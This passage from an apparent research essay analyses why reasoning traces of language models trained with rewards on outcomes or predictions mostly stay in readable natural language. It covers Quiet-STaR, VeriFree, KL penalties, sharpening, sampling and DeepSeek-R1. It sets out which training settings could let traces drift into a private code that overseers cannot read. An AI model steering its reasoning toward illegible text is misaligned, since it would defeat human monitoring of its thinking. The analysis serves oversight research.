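Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method explicitly regularizes thoughts towards being interpretable, but they expect the thoughts to be at least partly understandable because they come from a transformer trained to model language. The examples they print support this, including two fragments that a person can follow. In a passage on how to make magnesium nitride, the thought begins "so the equation of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride is" and breaks off in the middle of a formula, and the passage then describes heating the metal. In a passage on proofs, the text "The first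 of these tends to" is followed by the thought "in some sense - to be the more difficult", and the passage continues with the word "trickiest".

These few thoughts were hand-picked because they helped, and the paper does not systematically measure how readable the rest were. It does report an impression that 12-token thoughts became more coherent when they were scored on more than two upcoming tokens, even though accuracy did not improve further.

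Several of the accuracy curves rise and then fall during training. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the role of the thought tokens may have changed, since they weren't training on the test tasks. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reran the method in *Fast Quiet-STaR* and saw the same pattern, with GSM8K accuracy peaking near step 100 and declining by step 150. They also printed thoughts for a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The Quiet-STaR model wrote "1 1" after the word "half" and "Q: The" just before the answer. Their own version, which starts with long thoughts and shortens them in stages, wrote "1/2." and "2 + 1" in the same places.

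Huang and colleagues attribute the unstructured thoughts to incomplete learning, which seems a better explanation than drift. The model with the less structured thoughts was also less accurate, scoring 7.2% on GSM8K against the other's 9.8%, so it hadn't replaced English with something more efficient. One example is weak evidence, though, and nobody has shown that the decline after step 100 comes from a change in how the thoughts read.

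Huang and colleagues then removed the thoughts and trained a model to predict the next token directly, rewarding it for predicting better than the version that wrote thoughts. Mistral 7B's average accuracy on four tests was 32.0% before any of this training, 41.7% with 8-token thoughts and 41.0% without thoughts. For Qwen2.5 7B, another open model, dropping the thoughts raised the average from 53.5% to 54.4%. Developers who want better prediction may not need a trace at all.

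### A writer and a reader that change together

The zero slope above assumed a fixed reader, but in Quiet-STaR the reader is changing too. How useful a thought is depends on how the model turns thoughts into predictions, and the model learns to do that from the thoughts it is currently writing. An appendix to the paper describes how much trouble this caused.

The mixing head shows the problem at its simplest. Huang and colleagues write the mixture as a weighted average of log-probabilities. Let u be the weight on the prediction made with the thought, and suppose it is the same for every thought at a position. In the pencil example, the gap in score between a good thought and a useless one is then

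u × (log 0.8 − log 0.2) = 1.39 × u

If the weight u is 1, the gap between the two thoughts' scores is 1.39, and training strongly favours the good thought. If u is 0.1, the gap is only 0.14. If u is 0, the two thoughts score the same, and even a thought that allowed a perfect prediction would get no reward. The weight should rise only if thoughts are useful, which they become only when it is high enough for training to reward the good ones.

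Removing the mixing head and predicting from the thoughts alone did not solve this. The model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts and did not improve on any test. Presumably, learning to skip a distracting insertion was easier than learning to write a helpful one. A model that ignores its thoughts could fill them with nonsense without making its predictions worse.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried giving the model separate output layers for thinking and for predicting, but instability prevented learning in every case. They eventually removed nearly everything that could transform the model's outputs and had it write thoughts through the same layers it uses for ordinary text. They did this for stability, but it probably also helped readability, because the model no longer had separate layers in which a different language for thoughts could develop.

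In the signalling game, two agents adapted to each other. Here one model both writes the thoughts and predicts from them, and the two roles adapt through two parts of one gradient. The expected score is a sum over all possible thoughts, where each term is the probability of writing a thought times the expected score after writing it. Both factors depend on the model's parameters, so one part of the gradient changes which thoughts the model writes, and the other changes how well it predicts after the thoughts it already writes.

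The part that trains the reader could give a private code its meaning. Suppose "tallow tallow owl" means nothing to the model at first, so "29 pencils" has a probability of only 0.2 after it. If the model still tends to write the phrase where 29 comes next, the reader will learn the association, the probability will rise, and the phrase will start to earn a reward. Any string could become useful in this way.

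A model would have to produce a new code string in the right places before the string brought any reward, which is unlikely to happen by chance. "36 take away 7" helps from the first step because the reader can already interpret it. The co-adaptation that might stabilize a code will therefore usually stabilize English first. Partial changes to English are more plausible than a wholly new code, since a shortened phrase or a word used in a slightly broader sense keeps most of its old meaning while the reader adjusts.

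### Indirect pulls towards language

Apart from this head start, at least two features of Quiet-STaR's design favour natural language without being part of the reward for thoughts.

A thought can help predict human writing by drafting the text that comes next. Zelikman and colleagues note that some of the most useful thoughts were close to continuations of the text, like the one that ended with "the more difficult" just before "trickiest". A draft of English prose is itself English prose, so rewarding prediction gives the model some incentive to write its thoughts in English. The translation game lacked this incentive because the text to be predicted was German and the message was supposed to be English. The incentive should also be weaker when the reward depends on a short answer, because a draft of "29" is only two digits long and doesn't affect how the rest of the trace is written.

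The ordinary loss on the web page also keeps training the same weights on human writing. If the model's English got worse, it would predict the page less accurately, and this loss would counteract the change. But the loss doesn't apply to the tokens of the thoughts. Because a special marker opens every thought, the model could in principle write differently in its thoughts while keeping its English intact on the page.

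Some evidence suggests that the content of thoughts matters, and that they don't just give the model extra time to compute. Zelikman and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on "pause tokens", where a single learned token replaces the whole thought. Fine-tuning with pause tokens raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered it on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in several ways, but it fits the view that words help the model because it has already learned how to use them. But Zelikman and colleagues warn that there is no way to know whether a thought accurately represents the model's internal processing, and no safeguard against harmful patterns of reasoning that turn out to be useful.

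### Predictive rewards in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly have the model write one longer trace after a question, instead of a thought after every token. They reward the trace according to the probability of a known reference answer, which suits subjects like law or chemistry where a program can't easily check answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called VeriFree. After the model writes a trace, the training code inserts the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model gives to that answer.

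If only one answer counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the outcome reward on average. Suppose the English trace leads to 29 in 8 tries out of 10. An outcome reward gives 1 on eight tries and 0 on two, while VeriFree gives 0.8 every time. This averaging makes training less noisy. Like the outcome reward, VeriFree's reward does not score the wording of the trace. Zhou and colleagues also used no KL penalty, so nothing else in their objective scores it.

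They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes for 3,000 to 4,000 steps. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, average responses became 27% to 50% longer, and the largest model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. The models were evidently still writing out traces, though longer responses are not necessarily readable.

JEPO and LaTRO, two methods similar to VeriFree, had different results. Both reward the logarithm of the answer's probability, but LaTRO also subtracts the logarithm of the ratio between the current model's probability of writing the trace and a reference model's. This extra term scores wording, as a KL penalty does. If the current model is 100 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain coded trace, LaTRO takes about 4.6 off its score, while an equally useful English trace that both models are equally likely to write loses nothing. When Zhou and colleagues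 trained with JEPO on questions drawn from the web, the reasoning shrank until almost nothing but the answer was left, and the model ended up worse than it began. LaTRO showed a similar trend despite its extra term. On a cleaner set of maths problems, both methods improved the model, though not as much as VeriFree.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the cause is noisy data combined with the way JEPO and LaTRO train the answer. If a trace concludes that there are 7 apples but the reference answer is 6, both methods still train the model at full strength to answer 6 after that trace. VeriFree multiplies this training signal by the probability of 6 given the trace, which might be 0.01. Zhou and colleagues worry that training at full strength teaches a mismatch between reasoning and answer. This mismatch also matters for readability, because a model trained often enough to answer 6 after writing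 "7" learns to use its traces in a way that departs from their ordinary meaning.

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues compared these rewards more systematically in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, on maths problems with short answers and on two kinds of task with long answers, written proofs and general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. All the rewards they tested depend on the trace only through the reference answer or the model's answer. The average trace lengths, in tokens, were as follows.

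| Model and data | Before training | Log-probability reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, short maths answers | 327 | 299 | 314 |
| Qwen, short maths answers | 222 | 381 | 429 |
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 470 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 225 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 59 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 17 |

The counts include formatting tokens, so even a model trained to answer with no trace has a count of 5. On long answers, the log-probability reward therefore nearly eliminated the trace. The resulting models predicted the reference answers about as well as models fine-tuned directly on those answers.

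The probability reward did not change the traces on proofs, but only because the models learned nothing from it. These models reached a perplexity of about 3 on proofs. At that level, a 200-token proof has a probability of roughly 1 in 10⁹⁷, so every trace earns practically zero. The logarithm of that probability is about −222, which still varies usefully from one trace to another.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation for the collapse. They found that, before training, the models gave the reference answer a lower log-probability after longer traces, so the reward favoured short traces from the start. On problems with short maths answers, the traces also shrank at first but then recovered, presumably because working through a calculation helps to predict the result. On proofs, the reference answer already includes the reasoning, so a trace may have little to add.

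They preserved the traces with either a stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short traces, but both penalties made the models worse at predicting the answers. They also tried first training the models to produce reference answers after a trace, which stabilized trace length but only matched the results of training without traces. The collapse may not be inevitable, since models trained with JEPO for about ten times as long eventually did better on long answers than directly fine-tuned models.

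Reinforcement Pre-Training, a 2025 method, also moves predictive rewards back towards pretraining. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it as inserting traces at chosen points in a text and rewarding a correct continuation over the next few tokens. By that description, its score, like Quiet-STaR's, depends on how the trace affects the prediction, not on how readable the trace is.

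## 2022–2025: What holds a trace to natural language during training

The traces from STaR and Quiet-STaR were mostly readable, although neither method's reward scored their wording. When a reward does not distinguish between two ways of writing, other parts of training determine which one the model uses: the text it first learned from, any penalty for moving away from that text, the traces it happens to sample, and the size of the updates. Under ordinary conditions these all favour natural language, but some have a much weaker effect than they appear to.

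Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model given a certain question has a 0.30 probability of writing a readable trace that leads to the right answer, a 0.02 probability of writing a drifted trace that also leads to the right answer, and a 0.68 probability of writing something that leads to a wrong answer. The readable trace is 15 times as likely as the drifted one, but both receive an outcome reward of 1.

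### Where the 15 to 1 comes from

The model's initial tendency to write readable traces comes from pretraining. To predict human writing, a model has to use words roughly as people do, so it should give them roughly the same meanings in its traces. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adopts this argument in a 2026 proposal for measuring how much reasoning a model could do outside its text. The argument comes from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, who add the condition that other training incentives should be fairly weak. A reward on answers or predictions alone is merely unrelated to natural language, which they consider less bad than an incentive that pushes directly against it.

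Starting from natural language doesn't guarantee that a model's traces will stay readable through training. Redwood Research calls a class of outputs "natural-language-rooted" if the model began by imitating human media and still uses the same tokens. The definition explicitly includes cases where reinforcement learning has made the traces illegible in practice.

### The KL penalty and the 15 to 1 odds

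A KL penalty turns the starting point into part of the training objective. Write p0(z) for the starting model's probability of a trace z, p(z) for the trained model's, and r(z) for the reward. With a penalty of strength beta, training tries to maximize

J(p) = sum over all z of p(z) × [r(z) − beta × log(p(z) / p0(z))]

To find the best possible p, define a candidate

p\*(z) = p0(z) × exp(r(z) / beta) / Z

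where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(z) = beta × [log p\*(z) − log p0(z) + log Z]. If we put this into the objective, the terms in p0 cancel and leave

J(p) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(p, p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the result was already well known.

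Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The pretrained model is the prior, the factor exp(r/beta) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Two traces with the same reward have the same evidence in their favour, so their odds can't change:

p\*(readable) / p\*(drifted) = (0.30 / 0.02) × exp((1 − 1) / beta) = 15

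At a beta of 0.1, the optimum gives the readable trace 93.7%, the drifted trace 6.2% and the wrong ones about 0.01%. The drifted trace is three times as common as before because the two correct traces have taken up the probability that the wrong ones lost. A person reading the model's outputs would see more drifted text, even though the ratio between the readable and drifted traces is unchanged. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) states the equivalent result that each correct trace gains probability in proportion to its initial probability. Here, the readable trace gains 15 times as much as the drifted one.

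The readable trace can lose its advantage when the two rewards are not equal. Suppose the reward includes a small bonus for short outputs and the drifted trace is shorter, so it receives 1 + d and the readable trace receives 1. The odds in favour of the readable trace fall from 15 to 15 × exp(−d / beta), and the drifted trace becomes the more likely of the two when d exceeds beta × ln 15, or about 2.7 times beta.

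| Strength of the penalty (beta) | Reward advantage at which the drifted trace overtakes |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 |

If the drifted trace earns a bonus of 0.03, the readable trace is still ahead by 11 to 1 at a beta of 0.1. At 0.01 the drifted trace is slightly ahead, and at 0.001 it is ahead by about 700 billion to 1. The figures are the same if the drifted trace instead leads to the right answer 3 percentage points more often, provided training changes only the choice of trace. A very weak penalty therefore offers readable traces very little protection against a slightly better alternative, although it still protects them fully against an equally good one.

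Changing the type of KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's outputs, while *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses one that averages over the reference model's outputs. That version also leaves the odds between equally rewarded strategies unchanged, but a strategy still gets nearly all the probability if its lead in reward is large enough relative to beta. By the paper's bound, the drifted trace would get at least 95% of the probability if its reward exceeded all others by 19.6 times beta, which is only about 0.02 when beta is 0.001.

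The reference model matters as much as beta, because a penalty with a moving reference limits drift in each round but not in total. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum at a beta of 0.1, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. If the drifted trace has a reward advantage of 0.06, each round divides the odds of the readable trace over the drifted one by about 1.8. The odds fall from 15 to 8.2, 4.5, 2.5 and 1.4, and in the fifth round the drifted trace becomes more likely. Against a fixed reference, the odds would have stayed at 8.2.

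### Why developers weaken the penalty or leave it out

A strong penalty can prevent a model from learning the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of beta from 0.001 to 0.3 on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept solutions about as varied as those of the untrained model, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. A rival method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training reached 79.7%. On another task, MathIR, the success rate was 20.7% with the strongest penalty and 81.6% with replay. Keeping a model close to its starting point hurts performance mainly when the model can't already do the task.

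In 2025, researchers differed on whether to use a KL penalty. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with the penalty, using reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a smaller maths and coding model, was trained without it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also omitted the penalty in *RL's Razor*, as did Zhou and colleagues in VeriFree. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) left it out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* to see what the reward does by itself.

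Removing the penalty may matter less than the formula implies, because the formula describes training run to convergence and real runs stop well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a given KL distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as beta.

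### Training on the reward alone

Lochab and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, any model that writes only correct outputs maximises the RLVR objective, however it divides probability among them. In the example, splits of 15 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 15 are equally good. Which split training reaches depends on the path it takes.

The path is easy to work out for a *tabular softmax policy*, a simplified model in which every possible trace has its own adjustable score. The probability of a trace is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. When training follows the gradient of the expected reward, each score changes at the rate

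p(z) × (r(z) − average reward)

The probability p(z) appears here because a trace that the model writes more often has more influence on the average reward. The logarithm of the odds between two traces is just the difference between their scores, so

rate of change of log(p(readable) / p(drifted)) = (p(readable) − p(drifted)) × (1 − success rate)

At the start this is (0.30 − 0.02) × 0.68, or about 0.19. This is positive, so the odds shift toward the readable trace even though both traces earn the same reward. If we treat the wrong traces as a single option and follow the equations exactly, training goes as follows.

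| Success rate | Readable trace | Drifted trace | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (start) | 30.0% | 2.0% | 15 to 1 |
| 50% | 47.8% | 2.2% | 21 to 1 |
| 90% | 88.6% | 1.4% | 62 to 1 |
| 99% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 204 to 1 |

This is *sharpening*, the concentration of probability on outputs the model was already more likely to produce. Here it helps readability, because training that exactly follows a reward that is the same for readable and drifted traces makes the drifted trace rarer than the KL penalty would.

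Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general form of the equation, for any number of outcomes and any rewards. Lochab and colleagues derive a similar one for GRPO, the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. They also ran GRPO on a toy softmax model with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability exactly. Training concentrated the probability on the correct output that was most likely at the start.

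With a reward of 0 or 1, the feedback loop slows as the model improves because the factor (1 − success rate) shrinks. In the example, its rate falls from 0.19 at the start to about 0.01 when success reaches 99%. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the effect for such rewards when they describe a loop that speeds up until one outcome has all the probability. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which makes the slowdown gentler but does not remove it.

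### Wordings, styles and shared weights

The calculation treats "the readable trace" as a single output with a probability of 0.30, but a model can write a readable solution in many ways, each of them rare. Suppose the 0.30 is spread evenly over 100 wordings, at 0.003 each, while the drifted solution is a fixed formula that the model always writes the same way, still with a probability of 0.02. The drifted trace is now the most likely single correct output. By the same equation, its probability grows relative to that of each readable wording and it eventually dominates, even though readable text as a whole began 15 times as likely.

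So sharpening favours whatever is most concentrated, which is not always what is most readable. It could favour a stock phrase or a rigid shorthand. The KL-penalized optimum avoids this because it multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor. The readable traces together therefore stay at 15 to 1, however finely we divide them.

Which version is closer to a real model depends on how the model's weights link one trace to another. In a table, each trace has its own score, so raising one does not change the others. A neural network uses the same weights to produce every trace, so an update that makes "three boxes of 12 make 36" more likely probably also makes "3 boxes of 12 is 36" more likely, and the readable wordings rise together. Lochab and colleagues assume something like this when they treat each output in their theory as a cluster of solutions that share a strategy.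 But the exact result no longer holds when traces share weights. An update for one trace may make a trace for a different question more or less likely, and a theorem about a table cannot rule out an update that happens to make drifted text more likely.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reported evidence of such spillovers: outcome rewards systematically reduce the diversity of a model's outputs, and this loss of diversity spreads from problems the model has solved to problems it hasn't. A habit that is rewarded on easy questions can therefore carry over to hard ones where it hasn't been rewarded. This would apply both to writing clearly and to writing in fragments.

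Lochab and colleagues show that the solutions lost in training include correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 competition-style maths problems and tested it on five benchmarks. With GRPO, the model solved 34.1% of problems on a single attempt and 68.4% within 64 attempts. When they changed the update to give more weight to correct solutions that the model rarely writes, single-attempt accuracy hardly moved, at 33.9%, but success within 64 attempts rose to 73.2%. The share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem also rose, by 13% on one benchmark and by 45% on another.

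None of these results measures readability, which can fall along with diversity. Korbak and colleagues list older work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which maximising a reward made text both less varied and less fluent. Many of those rewards graded the text itself, often imperfectly, so repetitive text could score well. In RLVR, repetitive text earns the reward only if a correct answer follows it, which is a stricter requirement.

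### What the model happens to write

So far the updates have been exact averages over every possible trace. Real training uses a handful of rollouts per question, and it can only reinforce a trace that the model has actually written. If the drifted trace has a probability of 0.02, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of 8 rollouts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^8 = 0.149

or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, the drifted trace gets no direct reinforcement at all.

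When a drifted trace appears, it can become more likely relative to the readable trace by chance. Suppose a group contains one correct rollout with a drifted trace, no readable ones and seven wrong ones. The average reward is 0.125, so the drifted rollout has an advantage of +0.875 and is the only one the update reinforces. If the group had contained two readable rollouts, one drifted and five wrong, each of the three correct rollouts would have had an advantage of +0.625, and the readable trace would have received twice as much total reinforcement as the drifted one.

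In the table model, the odds shift towards the drifted trace only when it outnumbers the readable one in a group, which happens in about 1.5% of groups of 8. The readable trace outnumbers the drifted one in about 90%. The drifted trace is therefore very likely to lose over a long run, but an early lucky streak could improve its chances, because a trace that has gained probability is more likely to appear in the next group. Lochab and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, a model in which drawing a ball of one colour adds more balls of that colour. When they started their toy model with equal probabilities for all the correct outputs, it still collapsed onto one of them at random.

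Two training runs from the same model could plausibly settle on different habits if neither habit has much of a head start, but at 15 to 1 the readable trace has a large one.

The probability of sampling the drifted trace at least once rises from 28% in a group of 16 rollouts to 73% in a group of 64. The proportions of traces in a larger group are also closer to the model's true probabilities, so luck affects the update less. When a small group does include the drifted trace, the update can exaggerate the trace's worth.

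*Temperature* changes the odds at which the model samples. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales, so if we treat the choice of trace as a single draw, odds of 15 to 1 become 15^(1/T) to 1. At a temperature of 2 they fall to 3.9 to 1. The drifted trace then has a 9.3% chance on each draw and appears in 54% of groups of 8. At 0.5 the odds rise to 225 to 1, and it appears in fewer than 1% of groups. Real models apply the temperature to each token, so even a modest increase has many chances to insert an odd word into a long trace. This fits what Zelikman and colleagues saw in STaR, where sampling at higher temperatures let more bad reasoning through the filter. (Later experiments vary the temperature and the KL penalty directly.)

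Sampling is a fairly weak barrier to clipped grammar or stretched word meanings, because such habits can appear on every question in the training set. If a model drops articles in 2% of traces, the habit would appear about 160 times in 1,000 groups of 8. Training on every question updates the same weights, so the reinforcement adds up. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of a solution irreversible once its probability is far below one over the group size, but that is too strong for a general habit. A wholly private code would still be far too rare for sampling to find.

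Sampling also helps because the model picks a definite token at each step, so training can't calculate how a slight change to that token would have improved the tokens after it. Redwood Research argues that if such a signal did flow back through the trace, it would alter the representations in ways that match no human meaning, whereas reinforcement learning mostly searches among texts that derive from pretraining. The distinction is sensible, but sampling doesn't always prevent drift. In the older translation games, Lee and colleagues used policy gradients with sampled messages, and their writer still drifted from natural language.

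### How far the updates move the model

Even a trace that keeps earning reward needs many updates to go from 2% of responses to most of them. GRPO uses *clipping* to limit how much each batch changes a response's probability. Once a correct response's probability has risen by a set ratio since it was sampled, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. If the limit is 1.2, one batch provides an incentive to raise the drifted trace's probability from 2% to about 2.4%, but no higher. At that pace, it would take about 15 successful batches in a row to make the trace 15 times as likely. Clipping doesn't limit the total change over a run, and runs can be long. Mukherjee and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training at more than 8,000 steps.

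The best evidence that reinforcement learning stays near its starting point comes from Shenfeld and colleagues. They compared it with supervised training on one robot task and on three tasks for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (maths, chemistry questions and software tool use). The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested how well each kept its earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while supervised training typically caused forgetting when it produced similar gains. How much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

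One of their experiments tested something close to the indifferent reward on a small scale. A network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so an image of a 4 could earn full reward with the label 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Supervised training imposed one arbitrary choice among these labels and changed the network's outputs a lot. Reinforcement learning left the choice open, and the network stayed closer to the labels it already tended to give.

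To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two used the model's own samples and two used outputs from elsewhere, and within each pair one method also learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own samples stayed close to the original model, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. One of these trained the model only on its own correct answers, much as STaR does. Shenfeld and colleagues use the name RL's Razor for the principle that, among the many ways to solve a task, reinforcement learning favours those closest to the original model.

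The KL distances in the example show why this favours readable text. Consider some models that always answer correctly:

- Keeping the odds at 15 to 1 puts the model at a distance of 1.14 from the start.
- Writing only the readable trace puts it at 1.20.
- Writing only the drifted trace puts it at 3.91.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying conditions, that policy-gradient training converges to the closest solution, which here is the one at 1.14, with the odds unchanged. The softmax calculation gave a different result, with the odds reaching 204 to 1 and still growing, because it assumes a different update. The proof treats training as repeated filtering, in which the model discards its wrong outputs and fits the rest, and this doesn't change the odds between two correct traces. In the softmax calculation, training takes small steps on the scores, and the size of each step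 depends on the trace's probability.

The disagreement matters little for readability, since 1.14 and 1.20 are nearly the same distance and both are far from 3.91. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with digits also suggests that real training doesn't quite reach the minimum distance. When they worked out the closest possible set of correct labels and trained the network on those directly, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning.

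There are two reasons for caution. First, the experiments used models of moderate size and leave open whether the pattern holds at the frontier. Second, the principle concerns only the closest model *among those that solve the task*. If no readable traces worked, the closest solution might be one whose traces have drifted from natural language. Sullivan and Koller base their hypothesis about drift on that possibility.

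### Most of the weights don't change

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights in public models effectively unchanged. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, despite its long training. Supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. This seems like strong evidence that most of what the model learned from human text survives reinforcement learning.

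Sparse updates restrict the model less than they might seem to. The weights that changed were spread over nearly every layer, and the changes were nearly *full-rank*, meaning they were not confined to a few directions in each weight matrix, so they could still alter the model's behaviour in many ways. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase a tiny update. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the model performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

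So the finding mainly shows that individual updates are small. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with digits, the size of the change in the weights was a much poorer guide to forgetting than the change in the output probabilities. What a model writes is a better guide to whether its language has changed than the number of weights that changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that KL penalties and gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each update) had little effect on sparsity, and they suspect the main cause is training on outputs close to the model's own. That agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation of why the model stays close to its starting point, even if the sparsity itself is partly an artefact.

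### Properties of the method and settings a developer can change

Two of these anchors are part of the training method. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model starts with a model that learned from human text, and as long as the model trains on its own samples, training can reinforce only what it already sometimes writes. Removing either anchor requires a different kind of training, such as starting from random weights or imitating another model's traces. These two anchors probably explain most of why a reward that doesn't depend on readability so seldom produces a private code from scratch.

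But a developer can adjust how strongly these factors hold a trace to natural language by setting beta to zero, refreshing the reference model, raising the temperature, enlarging the groups, loosening the clipping or training for longer. A supervised stage before reinforcement learning can also raise or lower the 15-to-1 odds, depending on the traces it contains.

Sharpening is the anchor that developers seem most likely to remove on purpose, because they regard the loss of diversity as a defect. Lochab and colleagues aim for a model that writes every correct solution equally often. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how common the outcome is, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards. If either method treated the two correct traces as separate solutions, it would aim to raise the drifted trace from 6% of correct outputs to half. Neither paper tests how its method affects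 readability. The risk depends on what counts as a different solution. A method that compares whole responses by their probability could favour an odd wording of the same answer, but one that compares only final answers would not.

Developers usually tune such settings for accuracy, so they have no reason to keep the odds at 15 to 1 in the example, and on a task like MathIR they have a good reason to weaken the KL penalty.

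## 2025–2026: What models trained on outcomes write, and why most stay readable

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model with little beyond its pretraining to keep its traces in natural language. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and applied reinforcement learning without a supervised stage first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the reward as the sum of two checks, one for a correct final answer and one for reasoning placed between the required tags. DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the trace because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

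The adjustable anchors were mostly loose as well. The KL penalty had a strength of only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Over a run of 10,400 steps, that comes to about 25 new references. (GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so 0.001 here doesn't mean quite the same as in the worked example with the 15-to-1 odds.)

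The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and DeepSeek counted 5 to 7 times as many reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. An outcome reward can evidently change a model's wording a lot and leave it readable. Presumably the model came to write "wait" because going back over a step led to more correct answers, and "wait" already introduced second thoughts in human text.

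But DeepSeek also reports that the traces were hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese. It suggests that the mixing came from the base model's training data, which were mostly in those two languages. If so, the drift is fairly mild, since a bilingual reader could still follow the traces. A model that can use the Chinese word for "therefore" about as well as the English one may write either, and a reward on answers doesn't favour sticking to one language. The paper doesn't measure "poor readability" separately from the mixing, so it's hard to tell how much of the problem was something other than mixed languages.

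### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek then trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with readability as one of its aims. The process alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

- Sample traces from R1-Zero and keep those with correct answers and a readable format. People rewrite some in a conversational style, a language model rewrites more in the same style, and people check the results.
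- Fine-tune the base model on thousands of these examples. This is a *supervised warm start* (DeepSeek calls the examples "cold-start data").
- Run reinforcement learning on correct answers, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
- Sample about 600,000 correct traces from the result, discard those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and fine-tune the base model again on these and about 200,000 other examples.
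- Run a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness.

The added reward, called the *language-consistency reward*, is the fraction of the trace's words that are in the target language. If a 20-word trace for an English question contains 4 Chinese words, it earns 0.8. DeepSeek adds this directly to the other rewards. Ignoring the format reward, a trace entirely in English earns 2 if its answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong, while the mixed trace earns 1.8 if its answer is correct.

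This puts direct pressure on only one aspect of readability. The nonsense phrase "Tallow tallow owl, gate under marrow" would get a perfect score because every word in it is English.

The weak KL penalty probably makes such a reward more effective, because even a small advantage in reward can outweigh the penalty, and here the English trace earns the higher reward.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a warm-started Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, language consistency gradually got worse during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, maths scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on outcomes can erode a feature of readability at scale, since the model had already learned from cleaned-up traces and still drifted. But it covers one small model and one kind of drift.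 The lower coding scores may mean that mixing languages helped, or only that the added reward competed with the reward for correct answers.

It's tempting to estimate the cost of readability by comparing R1-Zero with R1, because *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for the stages in between:

| Test | R1-Zero | After warm start | After first reinforcement stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
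| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
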